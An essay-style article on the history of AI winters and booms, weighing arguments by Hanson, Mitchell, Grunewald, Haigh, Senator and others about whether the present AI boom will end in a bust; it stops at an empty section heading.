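# AI's Past Booms and Busts as Evidence About the Present Boom

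## What AI winters are and what is inferred from them

An AI winter is a period of years in which funding for artificial intelligence (AI) and interest in it fall across the whole field. Histories of the field commonly count two, one in the 1970s and one that began in the late 1980s. Each followed a period in which researchers or companies made large promises. AI is now in another such period, with far more money invested than before. How much should the earlier winters lower expectations of the present boom?

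In the autumn of 2025, commentators often asked whether an AI winter was coming. The business magazine Fortune (2025) noted that a Bloomberg columnist had asked whether the winter had finally come, and that The Telegraph, a British newspaper, had announced the next one. *Is there an AI Winter coming?* (2025), from Cambridge Judge Business School, attributed much of the mood to disappointment with a new version of the chatbot ChatGPT and to an MIT study, which claimed that 95% of organizations saw no measurable return on their AI investments. The Bank of England and the International Monetary Fund had just warned of a bubble. A month after its first article, Fortune (2025) described corporate AI projects stuck in "pilot purgatory" and investors who doubted that revenue would ever justify the spending. As of December 2026, the boom continues.

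### Booms, busts, winters, failures and crashes

Writers often use "boom" and "winter" loosely, which causes much of their disagreement. A boom is a period when investment in AI and expectations for it rise quickly. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed past AI forecasts for the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, quotes a textbook estimate that the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

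A bust is a sharp fall in investment or confidence that ends a boom, and it can be confined to one branch of the field. The historian Thomas Haigh gives an example in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023). In 1966 a US scientific committee issued a damning report on machine translation, and American funding for that work dried up. In the same decade, the AI laboratories at MIT and Stanford received generous military funding.

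An AI winter is a lasting bust across the whole field. The clearest case followed the boom in expert systems, programs that apply hand-written if-then rules taken from human specialists. Haigh's column *How the AI Boom Went Bust* describes a slump of two decades. By 2010, English-language texts mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as they had at the peak. But the slump may not have been worldwide, since South Korean AI funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

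*The prospect of an AI winter* (Grunewald, 2023) counts a fall of at least 50% in annual global AI investment as a winter. People can check this test, but it would also count a single terrible year on the financial markets, after which investment and AI use might both recover. The test therefore also needs a condition about duration.

A product failure is the collapse of one product or product category while AI as a whole keeps growing. Haigh's *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (2025) recounts that Amazon lost tens of billions of dollars on its Alexa voice assistants, while investors kept putting more money into AI that generates text and images. A market crash is a steep fall in share prices or financing, which may or may not slow research. In March 2000, Cisco, a maker of networking equipment, was briefly the most valuable company in the world because investors, who were right that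 the internet mattered, had paid far too much for its shares. By early 2025 it had dropped out of the top 50, even though its sales and profits were higher than in 2000.

### Chronology

- 1956: A summer workshop at Dartmouth College launches AI as a research field.
- 1957: The AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicts a computer chess champion within ten years.
- 1966: A US committee reports on machine translation, and funding for it dries up.
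- 1973: The Lighthill report criticizes AI research in Britain, and state support shrinks.
- 1974 to 1980: Usual dates for a first AI winter.
- 1981: Japan announces its Fifth Generation project to build intelligent computers.
- 1983: The US military research agency DARPA starts its Strategic Computing Initiative.
- 1984: A conference panel discusses the danger of an "AI Winter".
- 1987: The market for specialized AI computers collapses, and a second winter begins.
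- 2011: IBM's Watson wins the television quiz Jeopardy!
- 2012: The neural network AlexNet wins an image-recognition contest by a wide margin.
- 2017: Google researchers publish the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots.
- 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 2025: The Bank of England and the International Monetary Fund warn of an AI bubble.
- December 2026: The present boom continues.

Historians disagree about the winters in this list. Haigh says the 1970s winter never happened. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson, whom Muehlhauser quotes, called the period from roughly 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes", which includes most of that supposed winter. Grunewald ends the second winter in 1993, while Haigh says it lasted through the early 2000s.

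### Where the term came from

AI researchers themselves introduced the phrase "AI winter" near the height of the 1980s boom. In 1984 the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held its annual meeting in Austin, Texas. By Haigh's account, the meeting was starting to feel like a trade show, and anyone who could claim a few months of AI experience could find well-paid work. One panel was gloomier, and *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is its published transcript.

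Drew McDermott of Yale University opened with a worst case set five years ahead. In this scenario, the Strategic Computing Initiative has collapsed because its self-driving vehicles do not drive. The Fifth Generation project has led nowhere, and the Japanese government has left computing. Every start-up has failed, and large companies such as Texas Instruments have lost interest. Nobody can get money for anything connected with AI, so researchers hurriedly rename their projects. McDermott said some people already called this the "AI Winter". He thought this scenario and a milder version were both unlikely, but people were nervous, and he wanted researchers to discipline themselves and educate the public to prevent it.

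Popular accounts often credit the warning to Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky. Schank, also of Yale, did speak. Minsky was not on the panel.

The panelists disagreed about whether and how disappointment would lead to lost money. Schank dismissed the press as irrelevant and worried about big business. He said large companies were staffing AI groups with people who had read a book on the subject. When those groups produced less than expected, he predicted, company presidents would complain to officials at the level of the secretary of defense, and the government would listen. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, who had built the most famous commercial expert system, doubted this would happen. He thought customers who received something useful, even if it was less than they had hoped for, would become better informed and keep paying. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected a shakeout among companies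 but thought government funding would hold and probably grow. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University foresaw an "AI dusk", with a smaller and less fragile bubble. An audience member from a very large company said its small AI group was already trying to drop the term "AI".

At the end of 1987 DARPA abandoned its autonomous land vehicle, and the market for expert-system software soon began to shrink. Haigh writes that the catastrophe arrived "just as described", which is a slight overstatement, since by the same account speech recognition research went well and vehicle work at Carnegie Mellon laid foundations for later systems. Still, events came closer to the scenario Drew McDermott had called unlikely than to the one Ohlander expected. One case cannot show that either judged badly, since unlikely things do happen. But both knew the field from within and had a clear description of the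 danger, so a forecaster might reasonably want a method that relies less on the confidence of such people.

### Inside view and outside view

In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes such a method through the story of a school textbook. In the 1970s he assembled a team in Israel to write a curriculum on judgment and decision making. After about a year of weekly meetings, the members each estimated how long the remaining work would take, and wrote down answers between one and a half and two and a half years. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how other teams had fared from the same point. Fox, whose own estimate had been as hopeful as the others', replied that about 40% had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He rated their own team slightly below average.

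The written estimates came from the inside view, which means forecasting from the details and causes of the present case. Fox's second answer came from the outside view, which means forecasting from the record of comparable cases. Those cases, here the other curriculum teams, are the reference class. The base rate is how often something happened in that class, so the base rate of never finishing was 40%. According to Kahneman, a forecaster should start from the base rate and then adjust for particular facts. For example, someone guessing the height of an unknown woman in New York should start with the average for women in the city, and go higher on learning that her son is the starting center of his high school basketball team.

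Kahneman's team finished the book after eight more years, and nobody ever used it. He calls the accuracy of Fox's figures a fluke and does not offer it as evidence for the method. The case for the outside view is general and depends on a well-chosen reference class. People seldom look for one unprompted. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) found that decision makers strongly tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past.

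Fox could think of quite a few teams that had attempted the same kind of task, but a forecaster of AI has only two or three earlier booms to compare with the present one, and those differed in size, in who funded them and in what they were meant to produce.

### The argument from history

Muehlhauser reports encountering the view that AI has repeatedly been over-hyped and that today's projections are therefore probably too optimistic as well. Stated in full, this argument has four premises and a conclusion.

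1. Earlier AI booms promised much.
2. Those booms ended in busts, with the main promises unmet.
3. The present boom is like them in the respects that matter.
4. No stronger evidence about the present boom overrides the comparison.
5. So people should discount present claims about AI.

Discounting a claim means lowering its probability, or moving its predicted date later, because earlier claims failed. Someone who lowers a claim's probability from 60% to 40% after considering the history has discounted it by 20 percentage points. The premises do not determine how large the discount should be, and someone who applies a small one can still be quite optimistic.

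No single episode fits both Premise 1 and Premise 2 well. On Muehlhauser's reading, hopes for human-level AI, meaning AI that can do about the full range of human intellectual work, were highest between 1956 and 1973. Those hopes failed, but Haigh denies that a winter followed. The boom of the 1980s ended in a winter that nobody disputes, but Muehlhauser concludes that this boom had mainly promised narrow, commercially useful programs. He points to a collection of published forecasts that contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI, or something like it, from 1971 to 1992. The 1980s bust is therefore weak evidence about forecasts of human-level AI, and the failure of the earlier forecasts is weak evidence that a bust must follow.

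Premise 3 depends on why the earlier booms ended. In *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, Haigh compares the two eras and finds in both extravagant publicity, a need for the fastest computers and only a loose connection between the technology and human thought. But the older AI was mostly academic, was funded by government and seldom left the laboratory, while today's is mostly commercial, is funded by investors and runs on the platforms of large technology companies. If inflated expectations were enough to cause the busts, the present boom closely resembles the earlier ones. Haigh, however, explains that early AI was so exposed to the whims of government agencies because the work was concentrated in a few laboratories, needed expensive machines and yielded little with clear commercial potential. On that explanation the resemblance is weaker, because the present boom shares the expense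 but much less of the other two conditions.

Premise 4 raises the same question as the case of the basketball player's mother. Everyone agrees that particular facts can move a forecast away from the base rate, but they disagree about which facts about present AI are solid enough to do so and how far they should move it.

The conclusion can mean that funding for AI will collapse, or that what people promise for AI will arrive late or not at all. Either can happen without the other. In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be able to take over every human function in organizations in "much less than 25 years". That deadline passed unmet in 1985, in the middle of a funding boom. The reverse happened with American railroads. Overexcited European investors paid for massive overbuilding, and the banker J. P. Morgan consolidated the struggling companies cheaply in the 1880s, but the railroads still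 transformed the country.

A funding collapse and late results could each cause the other. Frontier research is expensive. Training GPT-4, one of the models behind ChatGPT, reportedly cost more than $100 million, so a collapse in funding could delay results that would otherwise have come on time. A run of late results could in turn drive investors away, a possibility that Schank feared and John McDermott doubted. Even so, revenue and investors' behavior are mostly evidence about whether funding will collapse, while measured progress and the record of past forecasts are mostly evidence about whether promised results will be late.

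People respond to the argument in three ways. Some accept it, including the economist Robin Hanson in *This AI boom will also bust* (2016). In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he holds that the current boom does not look different from earlier ones when seen from the outside. Others reject premise 3 or 4, citing the wide use of present systems and the evidence of scaling laws, which are fitted formulas for how a model's prediction error falls as computing power, data and model size grow. Grunewald's estimate of a 5% chance of a winter by 2030 is consistent with this response. A third group holds that the past cases are too few, and accounts of them conflict too much, to yield a rate that could support either a large discount or none.

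## The view that the present boom will also bust

Robin Hanson, who teaches economics at George Mason University, has predicted since 2016 that the present AI boom will end as the earlier ones did. He left graduate school in 1984 to join that decade's boom and worked as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA until 1993. He later said that he had gullibly believed the hype of the 1980s.

### Large pipes and small pipes

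His 2016 argument begins with an analogy to plumbing. An invention that made every kind of pipe cheaper could be worth an enormous amount, because most of the value of pipes lies in the many small ones. If the invention were so expensive per meter that it paid only on the very largest pipes, the demonstrations would be spectacular and the press would cover them, but the economy would gain much less.

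Hanson thought deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, suited a few very large problems because it needs plentiful data and scarce skills. Most firms want to predict a few simple things from modest amounts of data. Once the data is clean, a basic statistical method such as linear regression is usually enough. But firms felt pressure to follow the fashion and try deep learning on small problems, where he expected it to lose money on average.

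In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that computers put 47% of US employment at risk, perhaps within a decade or two. Hanson reasoned that if such grand forecasts were right, the technology should already be opening large new revenue streams across many industries, and share prices should have risen much further. Instead, he was hearing that most attempts to use it produced less value than the old methods. He concluded that the boom "must soon bust" to the extent that it rested on such hopes.

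Ten years later the bust has not come, and the pipe argument fits present AI poorly, since a large language model costs its user little and helps with small jobs, such as writing a letter or a few lines of code. Hanson now describes AI differently. *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, a blog post of his from about 2025, classes it as a general purpose technology (the "GPT" of the title), like steam, electricity and the personal computer. Such technologies take decades to pay off because firms have to reorganize their work around them. In 2016 he expected AI to have a limited effect because it was too narrow, whereas he now considers it general but expects its effect to be slow. He was writing about different systems, and both arguments may be sound. But he has kept his forecast without the premise that first supported it, which suggests that the forecast always depended more on the historical comparison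 than on the pipe argument.

### Has Hanson's test been met?

Hanson's 2016 post also offers a test for the claim that "this time is different". Self-driving cars might displace most drivers within a few decades. That would be a large change, but past automation has displaced workers at similar rates, so it would not show that this time is different. The losses would clearly exceed the historical range only if another ten occupations as large as driving disappeared in the same period. Even that would be less than half of all jobs in two decades.

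Nothing close to this had happened by December 2026. *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI specialists and 38 "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. The economists increasingly allow for extreme disruption from AI, though they are far from certain of it. However, Hanson asked for evidence that workers had been displaced, and the survey provides only forecasts.

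Waiting for the employment figures avoids false alarms, but it also means learning of a real change late. The test allows several decades, and jobs disappear only after firms have bought the technology and rebuilt their work around it. FAI's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) compares the period after ChatGPT's launch to a beach where the sea has suddenly drawn back and most people carry on as before.

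Hanson has proposed measures that might show a change sooner. In the 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he described O*NET, a US database of about 800 job categories. People had rated how automated each job was on a scale of one to five, and about 25 mundane job features predicted half the variation in those ratings. That pattern had barely changed in 20 years, and when a job became more automated, its wages and employment hardly moved. A break in the pattern would be a warning. But the ratings cover all kinds of automation, most of it unrelated to AI, and the stability he reported predates ChatGPT. His later post adds two broader measures, economic growth and workforce participation.

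The choice of measure can determine the forecast. In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a podcast episode with the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, one speaker notes that AI has automated only a very small fraction of the economy. Extrapolating that fraction, as Hanson likes to do, gives a wait of centuries. People who extrapolate the recent pace of AI progress arrive at 2027 or 2030.

### Impressive demonstrations in every boom

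Hanson's second argument is about the evidence people rely on during booms, and it does not depend on what the technology is good for. In the 2019 interview he listed earlier booms of interest in the 1930s, the 1960s and 1970s, and the 1990s. Each time, he said, people's main evidence was demonstrations of things no machine had done before. In 2019 the favorite example was AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that had beaten the best human players of the board game Go. He agreed it was impressive, but said the best programs of the 1960s had impressed people too. Some had reasoned that a machine able to play chess could do anything, because they did not appreciate how many other kinds of task there were.

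Hanson (2023), in *AI risk again*, applies the same argument to chatbots. He counts a burst of anxiety about automation roughly every three decades since the 1930s, each set off by new demonstrations. In an earlier post, quoted in the blog entry *We Remain A Very Long Way From Being Able To Automate All Jobs*, he argued that most previous booms also had cheaper hardware, better algorithms and more data, which some people cite as reasons the present is different. He also suggested taking an outside view by asking how often experts see radical potential in their own field and ask others to fund it, and how often they are right. He gave no figure, and without one the question shifts the burden of proof to the experts but doesn't show how much to discount their claims.

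His cycles are also hard to match to the history of AI. In the post on general purpose technologies, he describes four joint booms in US share prices and in enthusiasm for automation, with the stock booms ending around 1929, 1973, 2000 and "soon". The AI winter that nobody disputes began in the late 1980s, in the middle of what he counts as a single boom. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (Chauvet, 2018) finds a cycle of the same length, in which early success leads to philosophical criticism and unexpected difficulty. But it dates the rounds of criticism to 1958, 1988 and 2018, which makes the late 1980s a turning point. The third round of criticism did arrive, but the stagnation that the pattern suggests did not follow, and ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

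Demonstrations are also no longer the main evidence of AI's value. Hanson grants that millions of people pay about $10 a month for language models and spend many hours using them. Customers who keep paying have judged the product by using it, which the audience at a demonstration has not done. This weakens the parallel with earlier booms but doesn't remove it, because expert systems had satisfied customers too.

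### Mitchell's four fallacies

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains why people who know the history of AI booms might still repeat it. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she blames four mistaken assumptions about intelligence that AI researchers know about and still make. Writing a year before ChatGPT, she thought the cycle of AI springs and winters was likely to continue.

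The first assumption is that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence, so that any success on a particular task is progress toward human-level AI. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy, a term he took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon. Mitchell's examples are the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3, each of which someone described as a step toward something much more general. Hubert Dreyfus thought the obstacle to such progress had always been common sense.

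Deep Blue and Watson suit her argument better than GPT-3 does. Deep Blue only played chess, while GPT-3 could already do many kinds of language task, and its successors do far more. The fallacy is to treat success on one task as proof that general intelligence is near. Pointing it out cannot show that a particular success leads nowhere, because the real first step would have looked much the same at the time.

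Mitchell's second fallacy is the belief that what people find easy will be easy for machines, and what people find hard will be hard for them. Her example is the AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 remark that AI could probably automate, now or in the near future, any mental task a typical person can do in under a second. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that what is easy for people is often hard for machines, and vice versa. Computers can match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but it is very difficult to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. People misjudge this difficulty because they are unaware of how much work their brains do in seeing and walking.

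This point is a reason to doubt some promises about AI more than others. Mitchell lists complex mathematical problems among the things that are relatively easy for machines, so someone who accepts her argument should be more doubtful about household robots than about AI mathematicians. But she also listed carrying on a conversation among the hardest challenges, along with walking down a crowded sidewalk, and chatbots could soon hold conversations, at least in writing.

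The third fallacy is to treat the names given to programs and tests as evidence of what machines can do. In 1976 Drew McDermott, who later described the "AI Winter" at the 1984 panel, complained that researchers gave parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" and then believed them. He called such names "wishful mnemonics" and proposed using a neutral label like "G0034" to see whether anyone could still be convinced that the program understood something. Mitchell finds the same habit in an IBM executive's boast that Watson could "read" all the world's health-care texts in seconds. She also finds it in the names of tests. When machines outscored people on the General Language Understanding Evaluation, headlines said that machines understood language better than people do, but a program can do well on many such tests by using statistical shortcuts in the data.

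One way to avoid misdescribing what AI can do is to measure the work it finishes. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026*, Wiblin (2026) cites the software engineering that models now complete, judged by how long it would take human professionals, as part of the evidence that AI has accelerated. A working program is harder to misdescribe than a score for "understanding", although success at programming is little evidence of success in other jobs.

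The last assumption is that intelligence is all in the brain and needs no body. Mitchell quotes the deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who noted that the brain has trillions of connections while the largest networks then had billions, and trusted "the hardware people" to close the gap. She counters with research on embodied cognition, which holds that human thought, even abstract thought, depends on perception, movement and emotion. That research describes how people think, and doesn't establish whether a machine could do intellectual work another way. Mitchell herself says only that it is "not at all clear" that the parts of human intelligence can be separated. For intellectual work, this is the weakest of her four points, given what language models have learned to do from text since 2021 without bodies, but it is stronger for robots.

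### Expert systems and large language models

Hanson and Mitchell compare the present with the past in general, while Ted Senator compares it with the expert systems boom. In *Implications for AI Research*, presented at the conference of the association that held the 1984 panel, Senator (2026) describes both large language models and expert systems as ways of capturing human knowledge in a machine.

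| | Expert systems | Large language models |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the knowledge | Rules written by hand from specialists | Text on the internet, learned in training |
| Conference papers naming them in the title | 8 in 1980, 9 in 1982 | 2 in 2023, 72 in 2024, 264 in 2025 |
| Investment | About $1 billion in 1985 | Over $252 billion in 2024, for all corporate AI |
| Special hardware | Small numbers of machines, mainly for research laboratories | Chips from Nvidia and other very rich companies |
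| Known weaknesses | Unreliable outside their subject, unable to learn, costly to maintain | Possibly inaccurate, very hard to inspect |

The raw numbers exaggerate the contrast, since the conference has grown greatly and the two investment figures cover different things. Senator's more useful parallel is about jobs, because expert systems often solved only a small part of what a professional did. A program that diagnosed illness did little for doctors, he writes, because diagnosis is a small part of their work. Expert-system technology survived as a component of other products, such as database software, and he expects language models to end up as one tool among many.

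He also sees a parallel in how researchers behaved. In the 1980s, some wrote as if AI scientists were so scarce that they could choose projects from many sponsors. He thinks this attitude put off future sponsors. His first lesson for today's researchers is to be careful about their claims.

The differences Senator finds between the 1980s boom and the present one matter at least as much as the similarities. The main expense in building an expert system was turning specialists' knowledge into rules. Language models learn from text, without that step. The specialized computers of the 1980s lost to cheaper general-purpose machines with far more customers, but today's AI chipmakers have the customers and the money. Two of the main causes of the 1980s bust are therefore missing, though unreliability remains. Senator thinks and hopes that the present boom will deflate slowly rather than crash, and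 he does not rule out that it will prove justified.

### The argument in 2025 and 2026

Recent critics cite the faults of current systems more than past AI winters. Marcus noted in *Three years on, ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to* that some people had seriously expected language models to produce human-level AI by 2025. He is "at least modestly bullish" about reaching such AI by some other method. In February 2026, the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge gave a Royal Society prize lecture titled "This is not the AI we were promised". The synopsis in Stagetext's *Michael Faraday Prize Lecture* (2026) describes present systems as remarkable but "hopelessly inconsistent" and unable to tell what is true.

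Neither complaint implies that AI will stop improving or that customers will leave. Opinions about AI's faults can also change quickly. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, "slop". Two months later, Wiblin reports, he called them "alien tools" that were shaking his profession.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks holds a milder version of the view. When GPT-4 appeared in March 2023, he repeated his advice from that January in *What Will Transformers Transform*: "Calm down people." He expected valuable tools and a lot of damaging misuse. *Rodney Brooks sounds cautionary note* (2023) reproduces a passage in which he reviews a list of once-celebrated technologies. He says none lived up to its early hype, but nearly all had a lasting effect, in a form that people had not first imagined.

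Others expect the money to run out first. In *Digital Gods, Cardboard Brains, & the Coming AI Bust*, DeLong (2026) predicts a "spectacular" financial correction and says AI companies depend on "a circular flow of GPU money and belief" (GPUs are the chips that AI runs on). The writer Derek Thompson had been just as sure of a bubble, because he thought spending was rising faster than revenue could. He changed his mind in early 2026, after new agents became so popular that Anthropic's revenue doubled in two months. DeLong published his forecast after that surge, so the two disagree about whether such growth can last. The market crash DeLong predicts would not necessarily lead to an AI winter.

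Wooldridge has also said that a bust could begin with an accident. He told The Guardian (2026) that a "Hindenburg moment" for AI was "very plausible", because companies under commercial pressure were rushing out tools that they had not tested enough. The Hindenburg was the German airship whose fire in 1937 ended public confidence in airship travel. Senator likewise thinks a disaster with major loss of life or money would almost certainly bring heavy regulation and dry up funding, including for research. Neither of the two AI winters usually counted began with an accident, so support for this forecast has to come from present facts about safety and testing.

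## The view that the present boom is different

Past busts help predict the next one only if their causes are still present. People who think the present boom is different argue that two of the main causes are gone. Earlier AI systems rarely worked outside demonstrations, so few customers would have missed them. A few public agencies also supplied most of the money, so a few officials could stop it. Today a great many people use AI for ordinary work, and companies and investors pay for it.

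### Why earlier funders gave up

In Communications of the ACM, Haigh recalls that his database classes in the early 1990s taught small versions of methods that worked on real problems, whereas the search methods from his AI classes would have failed on such problems. Jeremy Kahn of Fortune thinks most past AI winters had two triggers: academic research that exposed the limits of a technique, and customers' failure to make it work.

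Some of those limits were mathematical. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that perceptrons, the simple neural networks of the time, could not compute even the rule "one or the other, but not both". *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) treats such barriers as necessary but not sufficient for the earlier winters. It lists what later overcame them, including networks with more layers, large collections of text and faster hardware. If those barriers were necessary, the same winters cannot happen again, although today's systems may have limits of their own.

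Speech recognition clearly illustrates the second cause, dependence on a few funders. DARPA paid several centers to work on it from 1970 to 1975 and then cut the work severely. DARPA's Ron Ohlander was asked about this at the 1984 panel that McDermott and colleagues transcribed. He said he had not been at DARPA at the time, but thought the agency had sacrificed the program for newer things it wanted to do.

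The winter of the late 1980s fits the argument less well. *NLP Meets the World* (2025) summarizes an account by the computer scientist James Hendler, who lists the US funding cuts of the 1970s among the winter's causes. Hendler also argues that expert systems succeeded in industry, but that AI researchers "disowned" them in favor of topics where they had made less progress. But the AI researcher Stuart Russell says in The Decoder's *Warnings about runaway expectations are growing louder throughout the AI industry* that the systems "were not making any money" and that the field did not find enough high-value uses.

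Both may be partly right, since a program can serve a few companies well and be of little use to the rest. Either way, that winter came even though AI had some useful products and some private funding. So the causal argument holds only if today's AI is useful to far more customers than expert systems were and its funding is much harder to cut off.

### Grunewald's 5%

Erich Grunewald made a detailed case for this view in 2023, when ChatGPT was a few months old, in reply to a Twitter thread in which William Eden had predicted a winter. Eden argued that AI was too unreliable, because most valuable work needs systems that are right 99.99% of the time, and these are far harder to build than systems that are right 99% of the time. He also thought that computing power would not grow enough to fix this, and that AI products would make little profit. For example, analysts had told him that a ChatGPT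 query cost three to five times as much as a web search.

Grunewald replied that AI looks unreliable because people pay most attention to its newest abilities. In one early test, GPT-3 correctly sorted at most two of 50 ten-number lists, depending on how the request was worded. About two years later, ChatGPT sorted five out of five. Five attempts is a very small sample, but it illustrates his claim that tasks become reliable once they are no longer new. He also noted that the computing power a dollar buys was doubling about every two years, which would close the cost gap with web search in three to six years even if nothing else improved.

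Grunewald explained the earlier winters in the same way. The Lighthill report set off the first, but he thought the underlying cause was that researchers had failed to achieve their grand aims. In the 1980s, expert systems did not scale up, and neural networks learned slowly and inaccurately. A dollar also bought roughly a million to ten million times more computing power in 2023 than it had with the specialized AI computers of the 1980s. Grunewald believed that good results would have attracted substantial investment even in a recession and without academic funding. He therefore thought the chance of another winter depended mostly on whether AI met investors' expectations.

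Investors' expectations can be lower than the public's. Self-driving cars had clearly disappointed people by 2023, yet as far as Grunewald could tell, investment in them had fallen little or not at all. He also thought most investors were betting on useful tools that would pay off within ten years rather than on human-level AI.

For these reasons, Grunewald put the chance of an AI winter by 2030 at 5%, defining a winter as a fall of at least half in annual global AI investment. One reader objected that the dot-com crash would probably have met this definition, though nobody would call 2002 to 2010 an "internet winter", because internet use kept growing. The reader put the chance of such a fall in AI investment above 30%, and thought an "AI autumn" of steady investment, wide use and fewer advances was even more likely. Grunewald agreed that investment could halve without a real winter. He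 said he had deliberately chosen a loose definition to show that a winter was unlikely even on terms that favored Eden.

That reply is fair to Eden but makes the 5% harder to defend, because a looser definition covers more events. Recent spending makes it harder still. 财联社's *前SEC主席重磅研判：AI确是泡沫，或在2028年大选前破裂并引发衰退* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites Gary Gensler, a former chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, as saying that big technology companies are spending five times as much in 2026 as they did three years earlier. If that spending halved, it would still be two and a half times what it was when Grunewald wrote.

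Gensler also says AI is already a bubble that may burst before the 2028 presidential election. *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era. It will fix it* (Stringham, 2026) cites a November survey in which 52% of fund managers expected one or more of the biggest AI infrastructure companies to announce spending cuts within six months. A cut by one company is much less than a worldwide halving. Still, 5% looks low as the chance of one very bad year for investment, though more reasonable as the chance of a lasting winter.

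Grunewald thought a winter would most likely come about because larger models stopped getting better, AI remained unable to cope with situations unlike its training data, or developers ran out of good data. His example of the first was a GPT-5 trained on far more data and computing power that "just turns out not to be that impressive". He thought new laws, a spectacular accident, a war between great powers or a deep recession were less likely causes.

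Senator notes that OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025 made people more skeptical about reaching human-level AI by scaling up current methods. Investment kept rising anyway, so something like his warning sign has appeared once without an AI winter. This suggests that one disappointing model is not enough to cause one.

### Haigh's two eras of AI

Haigh's column includes a table comparing twentieth-century AI with twenty-first-century AI. These are the most relevant rows, slightly reworded.

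| | Twentieth-century AI | Twenty-first-century AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Government | Investors |
| Who uses it | Rarely anyone outside the laboratory | Big technology platforms, widely |
| How knowledge gets in | People write rules | The system trains itself on masses of data |
| Where the knowledge is | In explicit code | Spread across the connections of a network |
| What critics say | It is empty hype | It is all-powerful, biased and controlled by technology oligarchs |

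The table's rows about knowledge help to explain the row about use. Haigh writes that during the 2010s neural networks exceeded expectations in one application after another. Companies packaged them so that programmers with only a vague idea of how they worked could build them into products. Critics have shifted to worrying about who controls the technology, which also suggests that it works.

The large differences Haigh finds between the eras are unlikely to be the product of enthusiasm, because he is a severe critic of large language models. He calls them "engines of bullshit", meaning that they produce confident sentences without regard to whether they are true. To test the ChatGPT of the time, he altered a famous puzzle in which a game-show contestant should switch doors to improve the odds of winning a car. Switching would not help in any of his six versions, but ChatGPT advised it every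 time.

But the table compares whole eras, and the most important case, the expert systems industry of the 1980s, is an exception to its first column. Haigh himself describes that industry as a brief flourishing in a long history of disappointment. It had commercial customers and private investors, and a winter still followed.

The first row also doesn't show how many investors there are. 虎嗅网's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), a Chinese study of 914 AI companies, reports that money is coming less from venture capital and more from debt and the largest technology companies. Capital spending by the four biggest technology companies has reached 2.44% of US GDP. Scott Galloway of New York University, whom 财联社 also quotes, says that demand for AI infrastructure increasingly comes from just two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. He warns that spending cuts by such companies could hurt chipmakers,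 data-center operators and lenders.

AI therefore still depends on a small number of funders, but their motives have changed. DARPA could stop funding speech recognition without losing customers, whereas a technology company that sells AI would lose customers to its rivals if it stopped investing. This gives the company a strong reason to continue unless it runs out of its own money or its lenders refuse to lend more.

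Investors who lose faith in one kind of AI also tend to move to another. According to 虎嗅网, funding for AI that automates office work fell by 86% in two years, and funding for computer vision by 67%, but total private investment in AI has never stayed at half its former level for long. This is good evidence that the failure of one kind of AI product need not spread to others. It is weaker evidence about the 1970s, because governments paid for most of the research then, so a fall in their support would not have appeared in private investment.

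### What researchers say about a new winter

In *The end of the winters* (2025), Carlos Fenollosa, who writes a blog for researchers, calls another winter like the earlier ones "pretty much impossible". He accepts that AI companies are overvalued, but argues that today's models would remain valuable for decades even if they never improved, unlike the mostly useless models left by earlier busts. If funding ran out, he thinks researchers would make smaller models with the same abilities. He proposes the name "AI autumn" for what might follow, as Grunewald's reader had two years earlier.

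This is a good argument against a long winter, because a financial crash would not erase existing models. However, someone would still have to pay to run them. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, who predicts a "bubble explosion", says that the leading AI companies all lose money and that investors in effect subsidize their customers. If so, customers would use AI less at prices that covered the full cost. The Decoder points out that LeCun has a stake in this, because his company is developing an alternative to language models and could attract money that left them.

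Russell draws a darker lesson from the 1980s. He expects investors to "run for the exits" if progress slows, and he thinks the collapse could be very fast. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, says in ITPro's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis thinks startups are in the midst of...* that parts of the industry are probably in bubbles, and gives the example of start-ups that raise huge sums before they have really begun.

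Some critics agree that this boom is unlike the earlier ones and conclude that its end will be worse. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025) says there has never been an AI bubble like this one, and expects everyone to bear the costs. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a mathematical model of how innovations spread through networks. In the model's unstable form, heavy investment generally makes each boom and each bust larger than the last. The model shows how a boom could differ from earlier ones in ways that make a crash more severe, but it can't show that AI investment meets its assumptions.

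### What people said in 1984

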